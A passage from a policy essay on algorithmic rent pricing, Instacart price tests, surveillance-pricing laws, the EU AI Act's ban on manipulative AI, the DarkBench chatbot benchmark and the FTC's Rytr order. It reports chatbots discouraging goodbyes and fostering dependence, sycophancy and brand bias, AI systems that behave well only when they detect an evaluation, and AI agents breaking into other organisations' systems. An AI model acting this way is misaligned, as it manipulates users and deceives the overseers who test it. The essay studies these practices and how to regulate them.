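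Tenants began suing within weeks. The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six landlords in January 2025. It was unclear how the courts would treat shared software. In 2017 the acting head of the FTC had suggested replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". If a person may not collect competitors' secrets and tell them all what to charge, a program probably may not either. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled in favour of Las Vegas hotels that had all licensed the same hotel-pricing software, but the plaintiffs in that case did not allege that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data.

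RealPage agreed to settle with the department on 24 November 2025. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the main terms:

- When it recommends a rent, the software may generally use only the landlord's own data and public information.
- RealPage may train its models on other private data only if it is at least 12 months old and does not come from an active lease.
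- Any limits on price changes must apply equally to increases and decreases, and landlords must set them individually.
- A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the department can extend by up to 18 months.

The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) points out that the settlement included no financial penalty or finding of wrongdoing. The American Antitrust Institute asked the department how the terms would stop RealPage from coordinating data and setting common pricing rules (*AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage*, 2026). The government replied that the settlement resolved the problem, and a judge approved it in 2026. North Carolina's own case continued, according to WSOC-TV.

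The settlement should make it much harder for landlords to use each other's current rents, which is the clearest part of the harm. But landlords can still use the same models, and Calvano and colleagues' results suggest that algorithms may not need private data to keep prices high.

Tenants received money through their own lawsuits. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements with RealPage and landlords in October 2026. The settlements cover tenants who paid rent between October 2018 and November 2025. The companies deny wrongdoing. If the White House estimate is right, the settlement fund is less than a tenth of what tenants overpaid in 2023. Even if tenants overpaid by only $25 a month per apartment, for the same number of apartments, the fund would cover only about a quarter of that year's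 overpayment.

Some governments acted without waiting for the federal case. In 2024 San Francisco banned rent-setting software that uses competitors' private data. Philadelphia, Minneapolis and Jersey City also passed bans. In October 2025 New York became the first state to prohibit landlords from setting rents with such software. RealPage sued the following month, arguing that the law violated its freedom of speech.

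### The Instacart test

Instacart, which bought the AI price-testing company Eversight in 2022, let grocery retailers run price tests on its platform. Each shopper saw only one price for an item and had no reason to suspect that someone else was seeing a different one.

Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes tests of Instacart prices in four cities. The think tank recruited 437 shoppers with Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union. The shoppers put the same items from the same store into their carts at the same time, but did not buy them. A presentation by two of the investigators, also titled *Same Cart Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026), describes five experiments in September 2025 in which volunteers took screenshots of the prices.

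Almost three-quarters of the items appeared at more than one price, and some at five. Basket totals varied by an average of 7 percent, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Study found Instacart showed different prices to different shoppers*. Shoppers saw five different prices for a dozen eggs from a Safeway in Washington, D.C., ranging from $3.99 to $4.79, a 20 percent difference.

Everyone checked prices at the same moment, so changes in supply or demand during the day could not explain the differences. The test gave much weaker evidence on whether Instacart used personal data to decide who saw which price. Instacart said it assigned the prices at random (Fortune, 2025), and the study did not show otherwise.

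Detecting personal targeting would have required many more shoppers. Suppose 87 people, about the average for one of the five experiments, were equally likely to see each of the five egg prices, and half of them had high incomes. The test would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference only if the richer half saw an average price about 18 cents higher. If a company charged richer shoppers 10 cents more, the test would probably miss it.

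The investigators also estimated that the price differences could cost a family $1,200 a year, but only a family that regularly got the high prices would lose that much. If Instacart assigned prices at random, most families would pay more for some items and less for others, and the differences would largely cancel out. The lasting cost would come later, if retailers used the test results to find out how far they could raise prices for everyone.

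The study came out on 9 December 2025. About a week later Reuters reported that the FTC was investigating Instacart's pricing tool. On 22 December Instacart ended all item price tests "effective immediately", according to BGR's *Instacart Ends AI Price Experiment After Consumer Reports Investigation*. The company said that two families shopping at the same store at the same time would now see the same prices.

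### Laws on personalised prices

A New York disclosure law had already taken effect a month before the study appeared. It requires sellers to state beside a price if an algorithm set it using the customer's personal data. Shoppers can then see that the price is based on their data, but not whether it is higher than anyone else's.

Several states and cities went further in 2026. On 23 July, New Jersey banned surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to set individual prices. The law also paused new electronic shelf labels for a year, according to PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026). These labels let a shop change prices instantly, though they aren't surveillance pricing by themselves because every customer sees the same price. A pause costs less if it comes before shops have bought the equipment.

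Berthiaume (2026), in *New York City bans surveillance pricing*, reports that Maryland and Connecticut have also passed laws on surveillance pricing, and that Seattle's ban, adopted in September, covers large grocery retailers. In November, New York City's council approved a ban covering all kinds of retailers. It allows fines of up to $1,000 for each affected customer or transaction but permits open discounts such as loyalty programmes and student prices. New York's state legislature passed its own bill in June. Clark (2026), in *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing*, reports that business groups urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill and that the state attorney general's office argued against them in November. Hochul has until 31 December to decide.

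These laws may not cover what Instacart says it did, because a ban on using personal data does not obviously apply to prices assigned at random, even though a shopper who pays 80 cents more for eggs loses the same amount in both cases. They would also be hard to enforce, because shoppers' screenshots can show that prices differ but not what data the seller used. To learn that, inspectors would need access to the software, or tests much larger than the one in September 2025.

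### Why Instacart changed faster

| | RealPage | Instacart |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Internal documents and estimates of rents | Screenshots taken at the same time |
| Who used the pricing tool | Landlords | Grocery retailers |
| Public exposure | October 2022 | 9 December 2025 |
| Company agreed to stop or change | November 2025 | 22 December 2025 |

Visibility explains part of the difference. Anyone could understand the egg prices, and Instacart could hardly dispute them. RealPage never hid its use of competitors' rents and even advertised it, but outsiders could not see how much its software raised rents. The best estimates still differ almost threefold.

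Legal uncertainty is a weaker explanation. It gave RealPage a reason to fight its case and probably made the case longer. But Instacart stopped its price tests even though no law clearly prohibited them and it could have waited for the FTC to prove them illegal.

The ability to leave seems to matter most. An Instacart shopper can go to a supermarket the same day, whereas a tenant has to find another home, pay for the move and perhaps rent from another landlord who uses the same software. In one Seattle neighbourhood that ProPublica examined, ten companies managed 70 percent of the apartments, and all ten used RealPage's software in at least some buildings. Tenants also could not cancel a RealPage subscription, because its customers were landlords. The landlords had little reason to object, just as sellers in a deceptive equilibrium have little reason to reveal a hidden cost.

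Instacart also had less to lose by ending its price tests, which were a side service for a delivery company, while rent-setting software was already bringing RealPage about $100 million a year in 2019. All of these differences made Instacart's practice easier to end, so two cases cannot show how much each one mattered. A better test would be a company whose customers can easily compare prices but cannot leave, such as the only internet provider in a town.

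## The European ban on manipulative AI and the tools for enforcing it

The laws on rent software, personalised prices and companion chatbots each cover one kind of product, while the European Union's AI Act bans harmful manipulation by any AI system. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, before OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o and a year before ChatGPT carried adverts. The ban is a good test of whether regulators can use a law that takes effect before the practices it bans have spread.

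### What the Act prohibits

The European Commission's first draft covered only subliminal techniques, such as images that flash by too quickly for people to notice. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the European Parliament widened the ban to manipulative and deceptive techniques. Under the final text of Article 5(1)(a), a regulator has to prove three things about an AI system that someone has marketed or used in the EU:

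- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. People then decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability, or a specific social or economic situation. To enforce it, the regulator must prove that the system exploits the vulnerability, distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. The regulator does not have to prove that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision, because people in these groups may already have less of that ability.

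*EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* interprets these terms. A company can break the ban without intending to manipulate anyone. The ban may apply if a chatbot learns manipulative behaviour because people rewarded it during training, as can happen with sycophancy. The company has a defence if the behaviour is incidental and the company took suitable precautions. Advertising and open persuasion remain lawful. The guidelines advise regulators to interpret the prohibitions narrowly because violations carry the Act's highest fines.

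### A companion that discourages goodbyes

In a hypothetical case, a 50-year-old man who has been lonely since his divorce uses a companion app for adults. Whenever he types goodnight, the chatbot replies that it will lie awake missing him, and he usually stays a while longer. After eight months he talks to it for four hours a day, sleeps badly and no longer sees his brother.

The technique is the easiest element to prove. The reply is false because a chatbot does not lie awake. The man's saved conversations would show how often he received it. The ban also covers people who recognise an attempt to influence them but cannot resist it, so the company would have a weak defence if it argued that he knows he is talking to software.

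Article 5(1)(b) would probably not help him. Under the guidelines, loneliness is not one of the vulnerabilities it covers, because anyone can be lonely, but exploiting loneliness may still fall under Article 5(1)(a). If he were 15, disabled or deep in debt, and the chatbot exploited that, the regulator could use Article 5(1)(b) instead.

Distortion is harder to prove because the guidelines require more than a minor influence, and in the farewell experiments, replies like this one kept people in the chat for less than a minute longer on average. The regulator would have to argue that the influence is more than minor when added up over hundreds of such evenings. It could borrow the test from EU consumer law, under which a practice only has to be likely to change an average person's decision. Where a system tailors its manipulation, the regulator may also consider the effect on a particular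 person.

Significant harm is the hardest element to prove. The guidelines recognize that psychological harm can build up slowly and is difficult to measure. Regulators should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Eight months of poor sleep and isolation might qualify, but the divorce could have caused both. A company is not responsible for outside causes it could not foresee.

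The guidelines show how much depends on this element with two examples of companion apps that imitate human emotion and keep users engaged. One falls under the ban because it makes users dependent and may lead to serious harm, such as suicidal behaviour, while the other falls outside it because it uses no further manipulation that is likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. An inspector who looked only at the design might not tell them apart.

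The regulator could try to show that the replies are likely to harm users in general. If 10 percent of the app's users would become seriously depressed within six months anyway, and the replies raised this to 12 percent, an experiment would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The company could easily run it by changing the reply for half of its users. An outside researcher would have to persuade about 7,600 people to use a substitute app for half a year.

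### Eighteen months without enforcement

| Date | What took effect |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban on manipulation and exploitation |
| 2 August 2025 | The Act's provisions on fines, and the deadline for countries to name their regulators |
| 2 August 2026 | The rules for enforcing the ban |
| 2 December 2026 | A new ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent |
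| 2 December 2027 | Duties for most high-risk systems, postponed from August 2026 |

The ban had no working enforcement for its first eighteen months. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) acknowledged in May 2026 that countries were still choosing their regulators, nine months after the deadline. National regulators and the Commission's AI Office began enforcing the ban and other parts of the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026).

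The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. OpenAI projected revenue of $35 billion for 2026, 7 percent of which would be about $2.5 billion. Anyone who suspects a violation can complain to a national regulator. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) warns that enforcement may be uneven because most of it is left to individual countries.

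The AI Office directly supervises the general-purpose models that chatbots run on. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine their makers up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the office was adding 38 staff and had opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The Commission counts harmful manipulation among the systemic risks that the new rules cover, so the office could address it without waiting for a national regulator.

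The AI Office's first known enforcement step concerned break-ins by AI agents rather than manipulation. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after their agents broke into other organisations' systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the request in October. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers those incidents.

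No fine or formal case under Article 5(1)(a) or (b) was publicly known by early December 2026. Four months is too short to conclude that the ban has failed, since the Commission took seven years to rule on Google's shopping service.

The EU has amended the Act through the AI Omnibus package, which postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The delay affects companion chatbots, because the Commission thinks those that recognise users' emotions may count as high-risk. The package also gave providers of AI systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the content those systems generate, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

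The new ban on sexual images fills a gap that the Commission identified in its May report. Article 5(1)(a) and (b) did not cover the software that makes such images, because it does not manipulate the victims into doing anything. Several people and organisations that the Commission consulted also raised companion chatbots and addictive design. The Commission replied that the existing ban covers the most harmful cases, and that it would monitor the rest and collect more evidence.

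As part of its evidence for the report, it reviewed 3,791 incidents from an OECD database. The database draws mostly on news coverage, so it is much more likely to include sudden harms, such as a fake nude of a schoolgirl, than slow ones, such as a man gradually losing touch with his brother. If the Commission waits for incidents like these before changing the law, it will act sooner on the sudden harms.

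### DarkBench

To find manipulative chatbots, regulators need a way to test many of them cheaply. In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt at a general test. They wrote sample prompts for six kinds of dark pattern and had language models generate more, which gave them 660. Fourteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral answered each prompt once. Three of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, then judged all 9,240 replies, including their own.

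| Category | What the prompts asked for | Replies with the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | A rewording of an opinion, to see whether its meaning changed | 79% |
| User retention | Friendship or emotional support | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Dangerous or misleading content | 55% |
| Anthropomorphisation | The chatbot's own personality, values or preferences | 35% |
| Brand bias | A comparison of AI companies or their products | 29% |
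| Sycophancy | Agreement with a conspiracy theory or false science | 13% |

The average across the six categories was 48 percent. Individual models ranged from 30 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Models from the same company tended to score alike, which suggests that company policy and training affect the results. Llama 3 70B showed the user retention pattern in 97 percent of its replies, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed it in 41 percent.

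The researchers wrote the prompts to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates do not describe ordinary conversations. The overall average also includes behaviour that may not be manipulation. A model that changes the meaning of a sentence while correcting its grammar may just be editing badly, and a model that writes a harmful essay on request is not manipulating the person who asked for it. Without those two categories, the average falls to about 39 percent.

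Kran and colleagues checked the AI judges against three people who labelled 1,680 examples. Each judge agreed with the people on 86 to 89 percent of labels overall, but a judge can score this well and still miss most cases of a rare pattern. On sycophancy, the judge built on Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the people 89 percent of the time but found only 35 percent of the replies they had called sycophantic. The published figures imply that people saw sycophancy in fewer than one example in ten, so a judge that never reported any would have agreed with them more than 90 percent of the time. The Gemini judge was also more lenient than the others about brand bias in Google's own models.

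All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to the chatbots of late 2026. Newer tests measure single practices more carefully. For example, Bhattacharjee and colleagues' sycophancy test accounts for whether the user was right, and Wu and colleagues could judge recommendations of sponsored flights by price instead of wording.

### What a short test misses

DarkBench tests chatbots one prompt and one reply at a time, but a user may receive thousands of replies over several months. Suppose a companion chatbot responds to 2 percent of goodbyes by discouraging the user from leaving. A tester who says goodbye 20 times has a two-in-three chance of seeing no such reply, while a user who says goodbye three times a day will get about eleven in six months. A larger test would find these replies, but it would not show how eleven of them affect a person who has come to rely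 on the chatbot.

Personalisation makes testing harder. A tester's new account has no history, and some behaviour, including sycophancy, can get worse when a chatbot knows more about the user. A company could also save its most persuasive replies for people it expects to cancel, and few testers would see them. DarkBench is even further from real use because it tests models without the private instructions that companies add to their products.

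Companies also change their chatbots after release. An auditor who tested ChatGPT on one random day in the second quarter of 2025 would have had about a one-in-eighteen chance of catching the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, which lasted about five days. Kran and colleagues suggest training models on DarkBench to remove the patterns. This might help, but a model trained on the test could pass it and behave no better elsewhere. The Commission's guidelines also describe a system that learns to recognise evaluations and behaves well only during them.

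A more basic problem is that suspicious wording and harm do not always go together. DarkBench marks down replies that foster a sense of friendship, even though a grieving person may need that. A test of wording would probably penalize such a reply more than the innocuous-looking hint that kept people longest in the farewell study.

### What outside auditors can obtain

Anyone can open an account and question a chatbot, and programming interfaces make it cheap to repeat a question thousands of times. Users can also download their own conversations and give them to researchers. Neither method reveals the company's private instructions to the chatbot, what it rewarded in training or the experiments it runs on users.

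The EU's Digital Services Act offers more, but only for services that the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 lets researchers apply through a national regulator for a company's internal data. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and be able to keep the data secure, and their project must concern systemic risks in the EU. The company can ask the regulator to change the request if it does not have the data or if sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets. Designated companies must also pay for an independent audit every year.

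On 31 August 2026 ChatGPT became the first chatbot on the EU's list, as BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) reports. Companies normally have four months to comply, so researchers may not be able to use this right until about the end of the year. They will probably struggle to get private conversations because these are very sensitive. Aggregate results may be easier to get, such as how a change in the chatbot's replies affected the time people spent with it. Most companion apps are probably too small for the list, although they have the strongest incentive to make users dependent.

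Companies that obstruct researchers risk a penalty. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, in its first decision that a company had broken the Digital Services Act. Pingen (2026) explains in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* that X's archive of adverts was too unreliable for researchers to examine properly. The Commission also found that the blue checkmark X sells was deceptive, because it exposed people to scams and impersonation.

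Regulators can learn more than researchers because the AI Office can demand documents and interview a company's staff. But they can only obtain records that exist, so a company that tracks cancellations but never asks whether its users are lonely will have no evidence of harm to hand over. The owners of Ethyl controlled the research on lead by paying for it, and an AI company can similarly limit what is known about harm by not doing the research.

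### The Rytr case

The United States has no general ban on manipulative AI. The FTC relies on a law against "unfair or deceptive" business practices that is much older than the technology. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. A law this broad can cover new forms of manipulation without an amendment, but how it is enforced depends heavily on who applies it.

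Rytr sells an AI writing assistant that had a function for writing customer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC accused the company of giving its customers the means to deceive people, and of unfairly offering a tool that could produce unlimited detailed reviews without regard for accuracy. Some subscribers had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. Rytr settled, and an order finalized on 16 December 2024 barred it from selling any service for generating reviews. Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented.

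President Trump took office a month later and made Ferguson the FTC's chairman. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the agency to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December the FTC cancelled the Rytr order, which had lasted just over a year. This was the agency's first action under the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

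The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives legal reasons as well as political ones. The complaint did not allege that anyone had published a fake review written with Rytr, or that the company knew of one. The tool also had honest uses, such as drafting a review for a real customer to edit. Ferguson had argued in his dissent that the FTC's reasoning would apply equally to the makers of pencils and printers.

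The lack of evidence of actual deception was a real weakness. But since 2024 the commission's majority and White House policy had changed, while the facts and the statute had not. Rytr had agreed to the original order, so no court had ruled on the case, and Rytr had no reason to oppose the reversal.

The retreat was only partial. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement with AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) reports that the FTC also wrote to companies to remind them of its 2024 rule against fake reviews, and describes a shift from pursuing tools to pursuing the people who misuse them. That shift would not protect the imagined companion app, because a company whose own chatbot claims to lie awake at night is deceiving its users directly, whereas in Rytr's case any deception would have been by its customers.

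European law is harder to reverse. Only new legislation can change Article 5, whereas two commissioners were enough to cancel the Rytr order. But a ban can lose its force if regulators do not enforce it. The EU also postponed its high-risk rules only months before they were due to apply.

### What regulators can detect now

| Practice | What outsiders can establish | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
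| Guilt-inducing replies to a goodbye | How often an app uses them | Nothing, if the rule concerns the reply itself |
| Favouring a sponsor's products | Whether a brand appears unusually often | Who paid, and what the company told the model to do |
| Manipulation aimed at selected users | Very little | Company records of who received which replies |
| Designs that discourage cancelling | Short-term effects on volunteers | The company's experiments and cancellation figures |
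| Emotional dependence | Signs of it in surveys and conversations | An agreed measure, and proof of what caused it |

Company data would settle most questions about what a chatbot does and whether it makes money, but not where attachment becomes dependence. Roeingh considers that the toughest challenge for the proposed KIDS Act too. Article 5 has the further disadvantage that the regulator must prove significant harm, the hardest element to measure, in every case.

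Ordinary EU consumer law is therefore a more promising tool for the next few years. It prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to change a consumer's decision and, according to the Commission's guidelines, does not require significant harm. The Norwegian Consumer Council's *Breaking Free* argues that much of the law needed against exploitative digital services already exists and that the weak point is enforcement. For the imagined companion, a regulator could test its replies to users' goodbyes within weeks and argue that they mislead users into staying. The company's lawyers would dispute whether staying in a chat is the kind of decision consumer law protects, but a court can decide that without first measuring loneliness.
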